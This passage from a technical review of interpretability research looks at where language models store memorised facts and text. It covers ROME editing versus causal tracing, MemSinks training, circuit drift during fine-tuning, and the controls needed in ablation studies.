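They used ROME to replace a fact by adding a single pattern abᵀ to the second matrix of one MLP. ROME's designers had used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit. Editing that layer achieved 99% of the possible increase in the probability of the new, false answer, but editing any other layer tested except the last also achieved more than 96%.

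If editing worked best where a fact is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. Hase's team found that the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

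ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation in success left to explain within a layer. But the team also tried fine-tuning, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share explained, and it helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as the tracing.

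Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", but they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry information while the model answers, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the answer. The success or failure of an edit therefore neither confirms nor refutes a tracing result.

The experiments used short facts, so their results may not apply to long passages that a model recites word for word. Deleting weights also gives the researcher less freedom to override what the rest of the model does than writing a new answer into them. But an ablation study that tests only the weights its search selected cannot rule out that other weights would have done as well.

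### Keeping memorised text separate during training

A claim about where a passage is stored may also be hard to check because the passage has no location of its own. *Memorization Sinks* tested this by training a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 short stories, plus 100 stories that it saw 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated text was 100 stories with random tokens attached. The researchers then used Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to identify neurons that might store the repeated text, and removed them.

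Integrated gradients worked well on the random tokens and did little harm to the model, but it removed less of the memory when the repeated text was ordinary stories. Hard Concrete also did worse on ordinary text, where it caused more general damage to the model. A method can therefore pass tests that plant random strings or wrong labels and still fail on natural prose.

The researchers explain this by training's tendency to find solutions with small weights, which favours reusing features the model already has. Suppose a passage activates four features, each with strength 1. One is unique to the passage and the other three also occur in ordinary text. To raise the next word's score by 1, the model could put a weight of 1 on the unique feature, or a weight of ¼ on each of the four. The sum of squared weights is 1 in the first case and ¼ in the second, so training tends to spread the change.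 The memory then depends on features that the model also needs for other text. The researchers prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network with a particular starting point, so it is only a plausible account for real transformers.

The researchers tried sending the gradients of repeated text to one set of neurons (the memorisation neurons) and all other gradients to the rest (the general neurons). This failed in two ways. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made the model worse at new ones. Removing the memorisation neurons then made it worse still, because the general neurons had learned to rely on their output. For example, if the memorisation neurons always add 1 to a score that should be 3, the general neurons learn to supply 2, so removing the memorisation neurons leaves the score at 2.

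LACUNA uses a milder version of this technique, in which ordinary text trains all the weights, including those in the masks. The weights outside the masks could still have adapted to the planted records in a similar way. The masks show which weights the records changed directly, but recall could also depend on weights outside them.

The method that worked better, MemSinks, extends example-tied dropout, the earlier scheme that reserved neurons in image classifiers. In the main experiment, 70% of the MLP neurons are always active. The other 30% form a pool, and each sequence activates a random selection of about a third of the pool, the same selection every time it appears. There are far fewer neurons than sequences, so the selections overlap and no neuron belongs to one sequence alone. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

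The memory collects in the pool because other text erodes it more slowly there, not because anything forces it there. The shared neurons change with every sequence, so what they store of a particular story fades before that story appears again. A neuron in the pool is inactive for most other sequences, so it keeps more of the story. Eichin's measurements on Pythia showed the same kind of erosion in recited sequences.

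With the pool switched off, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text. Switching off the pool in these models closed at least half of the gap between their loss on repeated stories and their loss on new ones, without making them worse at predicting new stories.

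The rest of the gap suggests that the shared neurons still hold part of the memory. The method also depends on recognising repeats. It still worked well when 10% of the repeats had wrong labels, but much less well when 50% did. The larger runs computed the label from a document's exact tokens, so two copies of a licence with different dates would probably activate different neurons. The researchers leave open whether the method withstands deliberate attempts to extract the text.

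Such a model is a useful middle ground for checking localisation, because its memories are ordinary prose and researchers know roughly where most of each one should be. A search method that can find memorised text should rank the pool neurons selected for a story well above the rest of the pool.

### Located circuits can move

A correct claim about where a memory is stored may become wrong after further training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. A circuit here is the set of weight matrices and connections between them that matter most for a task. The researchers measured each connection's effect by replacing the activation that passes along it with one from another prompt and recording how much the output changed. They defined the distance between two circuits as the sum of the differences in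 these effects.

The circuits changed throughout fine-tuning, even for tasks on which the model already answered every example correctly, so the changes did not only reflect learning something new. Attention changed more than the MLPs. For instance, on a task that requires copying a name from earlier in the text, the attention distance was about twice the MLP distance.

Some of this apparent movement may be measurement noise. When Chen and colleagues measured a circuit twice in the same model with different examples, the results also differed, generally more for attention. Subtracting that difference from the distance between checkpoints would give a better estimate of real movement.

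They also tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning shows which components to train. On arithmetic, training either 800 located components or 800 random ones worked better than training the whole model, and the located set had no clear advantage over the random one. In unlearning facts about biology, the located components did slightly better, with a forgetting score of 0.736 against 0.716 for random ones, though these figures come from one representative run out of five. The team attributes the difference to factual knowledge being mostly in MLPs, which move less.

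In a further test, they fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit afterwards, and then restarted the training, this time updating only the components in that circuit. This worked better than training only the original circuit. The choice of which components to train therefore seems to depend partly on the circuit the model has after fine-tuning.

None of these tasks involved reciting a training passage, but the same problem could affect work on checkpoints. Weights that matter for a passage at step 10,000 of Pythia's training might not matter at step 100,000, even if the model can recite it at both. Researchers could test this directly by training LACUNA's models further on ordinary text, with no masks, and checking at intervals whether deleting the planted weights still removes the records.

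### Controls for a localisation claim

In a normal model, nobody knows beforehand where a memory is stored, so an ablation study needs comparisons that could prove its claim wrong. The most basic comparison repeats the ablation with random masks of the same size. Because most weights matter little, the random masks should take as many weights from each matrix as the located set does, and weights of similar magnitude. Chen's team did part of this by keeping the same ratio of attention to MLP components. One random mask is not enough to judge how unusual a result is. Even with 19, a set selected no better than chance would do more damage than all of them one time in 20.

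The study should also test recall of memorised texts that were not used in the search, to find out whether the weights it identified are specific to the chosen passages or needed for recall in general. The two sets of texts must not overlap in content, because a search on one page of the Bible may well find weights that matter for recalling another page.

Average loss can hide damage to a narrow skill, so the study should also test specific abilities. The most informative tests cover abilities that resemble recall, such as copying a name from the prompt, answering questions about rare facts and doing arithmetic. If the model keeps these abilities but can no longer reproduce the memorised passages, general damage is a less likely explanation.

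Finally, the result should hold over several random seeds, both for the search and for training. Hard Concrete and BalancedSubnet involve random choices, so researchers can rerun them on the same model. If two runs select mostly different weights and both stop recall, neither selection is the memory's unique location. Repeating the training takes more compute but is feasible for small models. Neurons and attention heads have no fixed order, so researchers should compare the trained models by layer, component type and effect size.
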